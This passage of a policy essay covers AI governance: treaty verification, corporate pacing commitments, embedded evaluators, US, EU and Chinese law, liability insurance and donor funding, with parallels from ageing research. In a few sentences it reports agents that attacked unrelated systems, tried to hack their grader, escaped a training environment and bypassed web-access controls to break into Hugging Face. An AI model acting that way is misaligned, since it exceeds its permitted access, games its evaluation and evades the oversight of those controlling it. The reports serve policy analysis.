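When the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%. Many people expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage over every rival, which would make *G* very large. Others expect it to escape its owner's control, in which case winning the race would be worth little or nothing. If governments came to share the second view, agreement would be much easier and inspections wouldn't have to be nearly perfect.

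Each government also has to believe that the others see it this way. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If Chinese officials think the same about American models, each side's precautions will look to the other like an attempt to win. Detection also has to come early, because once a country has finished the model, it may be too late to make it stop.

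The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals without trusting each other, mainly because satellites let each side count the other's missile silos. Large data centres are similar enough to silos to make an agreement on the biggest training runs technically plausible, but software and research are harder to count than missiles.

### Time to ratify

The time treaties take to come into force varies widely. The 1963 test ban took two months from signing, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. The comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996 is still not in force. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate has to approve a treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. At that rate, nearly two generations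 of models would pass even if a treaty came into force as quickly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

Certification could start faster because it doesn't need a treaty that gives the new body legal powers. A few countries could set standards, write import rules into their own laws, and let others join later. Trager and colleagues thought countries could agree on the structure within six months of a summit. More than three years after they wrote this, countries have held several AI summits but created no such organisation, so the main delay has been political. A small founding group would be quicker, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that countries that had no part in writing the rules may be harder to bring in afterwards.

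### Who would control the controller?

A body that decides who may have advanced chips would hold great power, especially if the economy came to depend on AI. The countries that lead today could use that power to stop others from catching up. But they won't join a body in which countries without an AI industry can outvote them. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with this by reserving ten seats on its board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues want seats for leading AI countries, for other countries, and for experts from outside government.

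The body would be much more dangerous if it built AI itself. An agency that audits regulators can be obstructive or biased, but it owns no powerful AI. ControlAI's joint laboratory would have abilities that its private competitors could not legally match. Belfield's proposal would similarly let a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies carry out the largest training runs. Whoever controlled either project might rarely need anyone else's permission. Having separate organisations inspect and build AI would reduce this danger.

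Bostrom's open global investment model tries to spread the benefits of AI without creating a world authority. If a leading AI company is listed on the stock market, a teacher in Brazil or a pension fund in Japan can own part of it. Foreigners would then gain if the company succeeded, which should make their governments less inclined to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom would add stronger corporate governance, protection against governments seizing foreigners' shares, and whatever international agreements prove feasible. He thinks the model is very imperfect but easier to start quickly than a project like CERN, because it uses existing companies, courts and stock exchanges.

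Open shareholding is easier to start than certification, but it addresses who benefits rather than who may refuse. Shares go to people with money to invest, and the *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of humanity owned about 2% of the world's wealth. The company's home government would still set the rules and could change them. Shareholders who expect large profits may also want the company to go faster. Companies might race less if investors around the world were content, but if the company's judgement about safety were wrong, no international body could stop it. Governments could combine open shareholding with certification to address both problems.

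## Can companies and national governments restrain AI on their own?

No international body can block a training run, so restraint on frontier AI has to come from the companies that build it and the governments of the countries where they work. In 2026, some companies delayed training, let outsiders monitor them and asked for laws, and members of Congress wrote bills that would let officials block a model. But outside China, almost no law now in force requires developers to wait for approval.

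### A race to be safer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that one careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competitors can also copy any safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

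The best recent example is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic promised in September to admit some, and in October it let in six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November. This fits Amodei's argument, but the White House had asked companies for outside audits by then, so OpenAI may have had other reasons.

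A company loses little by using evaluators, but a long delay may drive away customers and researchers who want to work on the best models. Amodei also admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but speeds up the whole field.

By September, Amodei had decided that good examples were not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. His two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

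Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wants every frontier company to admit evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, Anthropic has committed itself only to admitting evaluators.

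### Promises under competition

In a policy published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if others did not. *What's Happening Now* describes the replacement as a promise to be transparent and to match competitors' safety efforts, which leaves the company much less constrained. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

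The race model supports this reasoning for a company with a close rival. But almost any company could use the same argument at almost any time, so a unilateral promise gives the public little protection once keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. A promise to match competitors is also weak because, if every company promises only that, none of them has to go first.

Companies still accepted some delays later in the year. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules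 as Democrats eye oversight*. Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it in research on making later models more capable.

These delays show that companies can wait despite commercial pressure. But each company chose its own delay and could end it at any time, and OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong.

The 14-day wait is also shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he proposes 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next. Suppose a generation of models takes six months to develop and all work on the next one stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would then slow progress by about 7%, a 60-day wait by 25%, and a 90-day wait by 33%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working.

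On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits of their own in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They accept that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

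One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity is easy to calculate but a poor guide to danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to break into computers if only one had extra training in hacking.

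Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their essay, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because having to demonstrate safeguards would seriously restrict companies if someone else could reject their evidence, though without that outside check each company would be judging itself.

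### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could provide some of that outside judgement, but their powers are limited. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. OpenAI's evaluators each work within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. No evaluator at either company has the authority to stop a training run.

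Amodei compares evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, while AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Karpf also expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

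Karpf is right about authority. His point about pay is weaker, because bank examiners also earn less than many bankers and can still find problems. But the pay gap is a good reason to restrict how soon an evaluator may take a job at the company, and to have someone other than the company pay the evaluators.

Even without a veto, evaluators could make companies' promises easier to believe. If METR confirmed that Anthropic had waited 14 days, OpenAI would have less reason to suspect Anthropic of cheating. Amodei considers this the evaluators' key contribution to pacing.

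### When competitors agree

Many people in the industry say they would slow down if the others did. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on a Saturday in September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in late November.

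Competition law is one reason AI companies can't simply agree among themselves to restrain AI. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to conspire to restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had any benefits. They might treat a pact to train fewer or weaker models as such an agreement.

Safety may not excuse an agreement to limit competition. An engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

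Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of such pacts. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But European law allows some restrictive agreements that benefit the public. In 1999 the Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models.

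AI companies can usually share safety research and help write technical standards. Each can also announce its own delay and see whether the others follow. Promising one another to wait would ease their fear of falling behind, but that promise is what creates the legal risk. Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a critic tells the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law has to be suspended so they can "form a cartel". A speed limit set by law would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

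The agreement they did reach restricts nobody's output. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
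- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, but it created no legal duties. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) notes that the companies already followed several of the recommendations and that such controls sometimes fail. The OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, for example, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

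*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord may make accidents less likely, but it doesn't require any company to slow down. The government has since pushed a little harder, and by early December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

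### What national laws require

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass the Act's computing threshold. To offer the model in the EU, the developer must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order a model off the market.

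But the developer does most of the assessment itself, and no official has to approve the result before release. The Act also restricts a model much less if a company uses it only for its own research, where AI would do most of the work of building better AI.

China comes closer to requiring a licence. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. In practice they can't launch until officials accept the registration. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers were expected to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and make sure it refused at least 95% of them. They also needed 500 harmless questions, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those.

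Much of China's review of AI services is censorship, and the rules don't cover a model that stays inside a laboratory. China's experience shows that a large country can review hundreds of AI services before launch and still have a strong AI industry. It provides little evidence about whether officials could judge the risk of losing control of a model.

The United States has relied mainly on state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He thought stricter laws were premature while nobody knew what form the risks would take. By June 2026 he wanted testing similar to that for aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release.

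Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The first version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version with two newer bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

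| Law or bill | Who tests the model | Approval needed before release? | Direct limits on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly the developer | No | No |
| China's registration rules | Developer, then officials | Yes, for many public services | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent organisations | No, but government could block it | No |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent organisations | Yes | No |
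| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Government evaluators inside the company | No, but government could block it | Yes |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Its federal testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

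Amodei's five principles for legislation are similar. He wants risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, mandatory testing by the government or licensed organisations, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the industry as a whole can progress. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases, which would come close to a national licence.

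A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further by permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Maura Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). As with any rule based on what a model can do, it is hard to know beforehand which models the ban would cover.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects Trump to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and so far only one Republican supports the SAFE AI Act.

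### How far one market's rules travel

One country's law can change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because companies around the world follow many European Union rules even where they don't have to. Suppose following a European safety rule everywhere would cost a developer $30 million more than following it only in Europe, but keeping two versions of its model would cost $50 million. The developer will follow the rule everywhere.

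Safety testing required in one place should also benefit users elsewhere, because developers usually train one model for the whole world. If they fix a flaw to satisfy EU regulators, it will normally stay fixed for users in Texas.

Delays don't spread as easily from one market to others. If Europe made developers wait six months before release, they could launch in the United States immediately and in Europe six months later. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union a model that could handle images, complaining that the rules there were unpredictable. A company can also leave a market if a rule costs it more than it earns there. China's registration rules have even less influence on American developers, because the leading developers don't offer their chatbots in China.

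American law could do more because so many of the leading developers are in the United States. Congress could regulate training, and a company would find it hard to move its staff and data centres abroad. But this would not slow Chinese companies. Amodei proposes combining domestic limits with tighter controls on chip sales to China, a ban on Chinese companies renting data centres remotely, and protection of American models from theft and copying. American companies could then wait only as long as their lead allows, unless talks with China produce some restraint there too.

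### Who gains from the rules?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. A company with thousands of staff and a trillion-dollar valuation can afford auditors that a new competitor can't, and a limit on the rate of progress might preserve the current leader's advantage. The timing has added to the suspicion. Scientific American notes that Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after it confidentially filed to go public.

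There is some evidence for the charge. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The principles Amodei published six weeks later are much tougher, so the test will be which bills the company spends money supporting.

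Karpf shares Sacks's distrust but wants the government to enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also thinks regulation is necessary but shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their position is more convincing than Sacks's, because it is hard to see why companies that can't be trusted to write the rules should be trusted to police themselves without any.

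A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November attacked Anthropic more directly, calling it "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the pause commitments Anthropic had dropped. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Amodei argues that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies or authoritarian states would build the technology first. That may be true, but competitors can say the same about Anthropic, and the public cannot easily check which of them is right.

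Other critics oppose slowing AI at all. Trump says he won't "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution, and many of his allies worry more about losing to China than about losing control of AI. Delay also sacrifices lives and growth, losses that Bostrom and Jones tried to calculate. These are good reasons to keep a speed limit brief and review it often. They are weaker reasons to oppose testing, which may add only weeks and could find flaws that would let a foreign government steal or misuse a model.

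### How to tell whether restraint worked

Comparing release dates before and after a rule takes effect would reveal only large delays. Suppose the gap between generations of models normally varies by about a month. Researchers would need roughly 70 releases from before the rule and 70 from after it to have a good chance of detecting a 14-day delay, though a 75-day delay might show up after a handful. A longer gap also wouldn't prove that the rule had caused it, because developers postpone models when chips arrive late or a training run fails.

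Evidence of restraint would be more convincing if evaluators recorded that a company was ready to train or release a model, waited because of a rule, and changed something in the meantime. Researchers could also compare companies that are subject to a rule with companies that aren't, as Grabowski and colleagues compared American and British drugs. If many developers began training models just below a legal threshold, that would show the law was affecting their choices, though not necessarily making anyone safer. A rise in the share of computing power used for safety work would be better evidence that AI development was changing direction.

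Anthropic's postponed training run is a small test that outsiders could follow now. METR could report what the company improved between November and January, and later releases would show whether Anthropic made up the lost time. If it did so by using more chips, the two-month delay might still have improved security, but it wouldn't have slowed AI.

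## What should supporters fund and build under each account?

Supporters of a technology can pay for work that companies and governments neglect, and what they should fund depends on what they think is holding the technology back. If it needs global permission, agreement and trust are scarce, so the money should go to diplomacy, ways to check that promises are kept, public persuasion and a body competent to decide. If it advances through many separate decisions, the money is better spent on laboratories, trials, new companies, patient groups and campaigns for lighter national rules.

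### Paying for results

A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed. In XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition launched in 2023, teams must develop a treatment that takes a year or less and restores at least ten years' worth of lost muscle, brain and immune function in people aged 50 to 90. Community Impact (2025) reports that more than 600 teams from 58 countries entered and that the top 40 received $250,000 each. In August 2026 the organisers named 20 finalists and gave ten of them $1 million each. The finalists have until 2029 to run their trials, and up to $81 million will follow in 2030, according to XPRIZE's *20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging*.

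Nobody knows yet whether any of these treatments works, so the foundation's first prize, $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, is a better guide to what prizes can do. By the foundation's count, teams spent more than $100 million competing for it before one won in 2004. But the winning team spent about $25 million, so it needed a rich backer who cared about more than the prize. The ageing competition has the same limitation. If all 20 finalists had an equal chance of the full $81 million, each could expect about $4 million, which wouldn't pay for a large trial. Still, the competition should at least produce better evidence from one of the ten winners in August, Minicircle, the company that sold its gene therapy in Próspera on thin evidence.

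An advance purchase commitment also pays for results, but it buys a product instead of rewarding a discovery. It addresses companies' fear that once they have built a factory, governments will bargain the price down until they can't recover their costs. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that each company promised ten years' supply at no more than $3.50 a dose, in return for a share of the fund proportional to the number of doses it promised. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. If the scheme had only added a subsidy to each dose, a single supplier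 could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole $1.5 billion.

By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. That is about $2,100 of the fund per life saved if all of those lives were saved because of the commitment, or $21,000 if a tenth were. To gauge the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which poorer countries were introducing at about the same time without a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

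A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence, and Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, admit that they have no valid way to tell what would have happened without it. Gavi, the alliance that ran the scheme, concludes in its *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* that other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization also helped. But the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance that the scheme sped it up would justify its cost.

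This would be hard to copy for ageing. Pneumococcal vaccines were already in late trials, so the donors could describe what they wanted to buy. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) found in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design depends heavily on how far along a product is in development. No ageing drug is far enough along for anyone to write the contract.

### Paying for research

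Where there is nothing to buy, a public agency can pay for the research directly. ARPA-H, an American agency for ambitious health research, is spending up to $144 million over five years on seven teams that work on ageing. The teams have contracts instead of grants, and their funding depends on reaching milestones. The main aim is to find early changes in the body that predict health much later, so that a trial could take one to three years instead of decades. A team in San Antonio will also test rapamycin and two other approved drugs in a late-stage trial.

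The programme has no results yet. ARPA-H copies DARPA, the American military's research agency. In 2013 DARPA awarded the drug company Moderna up to $25 million to work on messenger-RNA medicines, seven years before Moderna used the technology to make a covid vaccine. People remember that award because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how the average project does. But it shows that a funder can back a technology early without first persuading other countries, or even most scientists, that it will work.

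### Making developers carry the risk

Liability needs no research budget, but it works only if the developer can pay. The best-known solution is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the owner of each American nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor, which gives each owner a reason to care how carefully the others run their plants. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that the two layers together come to about $15.5 billion, which a surcharge can raise to $16.3 billion.

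After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A much worse accident would exhaust the scheme. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. The industry owes nothing above the limit, and Congress has to decide whether to help. The limit encouraged companies to build reactors by leaving the public with the largest risks.

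AI developers have much less cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says that OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of insurance, and that specialist AI policies usually cover at most $25–50 million per customer. State regulators have also approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from ordinary business policies.

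Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and barring them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would prefer them to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, because its members would lose money from one another's mistakes and would have reason to share safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but he also expects that the policy would do almost nothing for safety if the law required only about $100 million of cover from many companies and let insurers exclude catastrophes.

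Cover would be expensive. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and that they might not offer more than $500 million. For a nuclear site, $500 million of cover costs about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the limit. Insurers know far more about reactors than about AI agents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over what counts as an AI incident.

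Compulsory insurance can also turn into prior approval. If the law forbids training without cover and only one insurer offers it, that insurer can refuse a project just as a licensing agency could, though it answers to its owners instead of to voters. No insurer can compensate anybody for human extinction. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would cap what developers owe, as the nuclear law does, because bankruptcy limits it anyway. Insurance is therefore a sensible way to handle disasters costing billions, but not much larger ones.

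Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both prefer existing American liability law to new safety rules, but there are few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user would owe damages for a rogue agent (Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Donors could pay for legal work and a public record of incidents, both of which are cheap and useful to courts and insurers.

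Insurers have often turned such records into technical standards. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. CSIS notes that the association's model codes become binding only when states and cities adopt them, which they almost always do. Car insurers founded a crash-testing institute in 1959. The institute has found that drivers of cars with its top rating in one frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst rating, though part of the difference may be that careful drivers choose safer cars. The test still shows how a private standard can change an industry when failure is easy to define, but nobody has an equally good test for whether an AI model will obey its owners.

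### Paying for agreement

CERN is the usual model for a joint research body. Its 25 member states will contribute CHF 1.23 billion in 2026, in shares that depend on national income. Germany pays 20%, Britain 15%, France 13% and Italy 10%, while Estonia pays less than 0.2%. Associate members, which include both India and Pakistan, add CHF 43 million, according to CERN. Member states also get supply contracts, and CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* tracks whether each state's share of those contracts matches its share of the budget.

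At CERN, contributing more money gives a state some influence, but not control. According to a cover note to the *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the finance committee's recommendation needed the support of a majority of the states voting, and the states in favour had to supply at least 51% of all contributions. The four largest contributors could block it together, but none could do so alone.

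CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, a project no member would have paid for alone. A similar joint laboratory for AI would need much more money if it built the most powerful models. The 290,000 chips for the largest training run discussed earlier would cost nearly $9 billion at $30,000 each, several times what CERN's members pay in a year. A joint laboratory that only tested and studied other people's models could operate with far less money, and it wouldn't add another competitor.

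Scientific panels are cheaper still. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has usually spent less than CHF 10 million a year, because volunteer scientists write its reports. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to deny the findings later. But governments given the same facts may still want different things, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the panel's first report in 1990.

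Money can sometimes persuade reluctant countries to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside, and in 1990 its members added a fund to pay poorer countries for switching to chemicals that don't destroy ozone. China and India joined soon afterwards. Richer countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, and the world has stopped producing almost all of the chemicals the treaty first covered. An AI treaty might need something similar, such as access to approved models for countries that agree not to build their own.

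Private donors can do more to build trust between rival governments than they might expect. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Donors paid for the American side. The American government had doubted that the Soviet Union would ever allow monitors on its territory, and the project showed that it would. The following year the two governments signed a missile treaty with on-site inspections. The sensors were not the main reason for the treaty, but they removed one argument against trying to negotiate inspections.

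A global regulator would also need to be able to approve applications. The Seabed Authority has gone decades without approving or refusing a commercial mine, and a regulator that did the same with ageing drugs would in practice ban them. A regulator needs things like enough expert staff, a stated standard of proof and a deadline. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in exchange for deadlines, and approvals became much faster. But the deadline shouldn't be so tight that staff approve drugs just to meet it, as Daniel Carpenter's work on rushed approvals shows.

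### Two donors with $100 million

Suppose one donor has $100 million to extend healthy lifespan and another has $100 million for AI safety. The amounts below are illustrative, except that the metformin trial would cost $45–70 million.

| Healthy lifespan | If progress comes from separate choices | If global permission is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin trial | $60m | $60m |
| Early measurements that predict later health | $20m | $10m |
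| Prizes and grants for new treatments | $15m | – |
| Patient groups and national rules | $5m | – |
| Agreement between regulators on proof | – | $10m |
| Public assemblies in several countries | – | $10m |
| Access for poorer countries | – | $10m |

| AI safety | If progress comes from separate choices | If global permission is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making models safe | $40m | $15m |
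| Independent testing | $20m | $20m |
| Defences, such as secure software | $25m | – |
| Standards, incident records and liability law | $15m | $5m |
| Ways to verify chips and training runs | – | $35m |
| Diplomacy and training for inspectors | – | $15m |
| Public information and assemblies | – | $10m |

The first donor would spend at least $70 million in the same way under both accounts. A world body, a national regulator and a cautious patient would all need a trial before accepting a drug for ageing, so the donor can start with the trial and leave the argument about permission for later. One trial could produce disappointing results, but no company will pay for it, so the donor's money is unlikely to replace anyone else's.

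Only $40 million of the second donor's money goes to work that is valuable under both accounts. Independent testing is useful to customers, insurers, national regulators and international inspectors. Inspectors and chip registers would be much less useful without an agreement, although companies that promise one another to slow down could use some of the same checks.

A donor who doubts that governments will agree to a treaty might still fund research on how to verify one. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that governments will want a treaty within five years, and that $35 million of research would raise the chance that they could verify it from 30% to 60%. The money then adds six percentage points to the chance of a treaty that works. How good a use of $35 million this is depends on how much a treaty would reduce the danger. But the research has to start before governments ask for it,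 because a crisis might give them only months to agree.

### Does waiting for permission starve useful work?

People who favour separate decisions often argue that waiting for permission is also a decision, and that it has victims too. The history of IVF in the United States supports them. Nobody there had to defend a ban on federally funded IVF research, because letting the ethics board lapse had the same effect.

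The metformin trial is evidence against blaming permission for everything, though, because it has the FDA's agreement but not the money. Removing regulations wouldn't fund it. The vaccine scheme also complicates the argument, since five governments had to agree before it was funded, and their agreement probably got vaccines to children sooner.

The claim that transformative technologies need global permission is right about work that can't lawfully or practically begin without an approval nobody is ready to give, but not about the large amount of work that needs only funding. People who sincerely want the world to decide about AI or ageing have a particular duty to fund this second kind of work, because without it the world will have nothing to base its decision on.

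### Does funding first make agreement impossible?

Supporters of global permission have the opposite worry, that money creates companies that then fight the rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the California law lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft bill would prevent stronger rules at a time when Congress was unusually willing to act.

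But "impossible" is too strong. Within two months of that leak, members of Congress had proposed the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues call the strongest AI bills so far. Industry may still defeat these bills. The ozone treaty is firmer evidence, because governments agreed to restrict ozone-depleting chemicals after companies had been selling them for more than fifty years.

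Early funding seems to change the terms that governments later set. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American nuclear companies got a cap on their liability. If AI companies are much richer by the time governments negotiate, they will probably get similarly favourable terms. That is a reason to settle liability and inspection rules early, while developers still need something from the public.

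Funders can also attach conditions from the start. The pneumococcal donors got a price limit in return for their subsidy, and ARPA-H can stop paying a team that misses its milestones. Without any new law, the US National Institutes of Health required laboratories that wanted its grants to follow its recombinant DNA guidelines. An investor in an AI company could insist on outside testing and public reports of serious incidents, but only before investing, and only if the company can't easily find another investor who doesn't ask for them.
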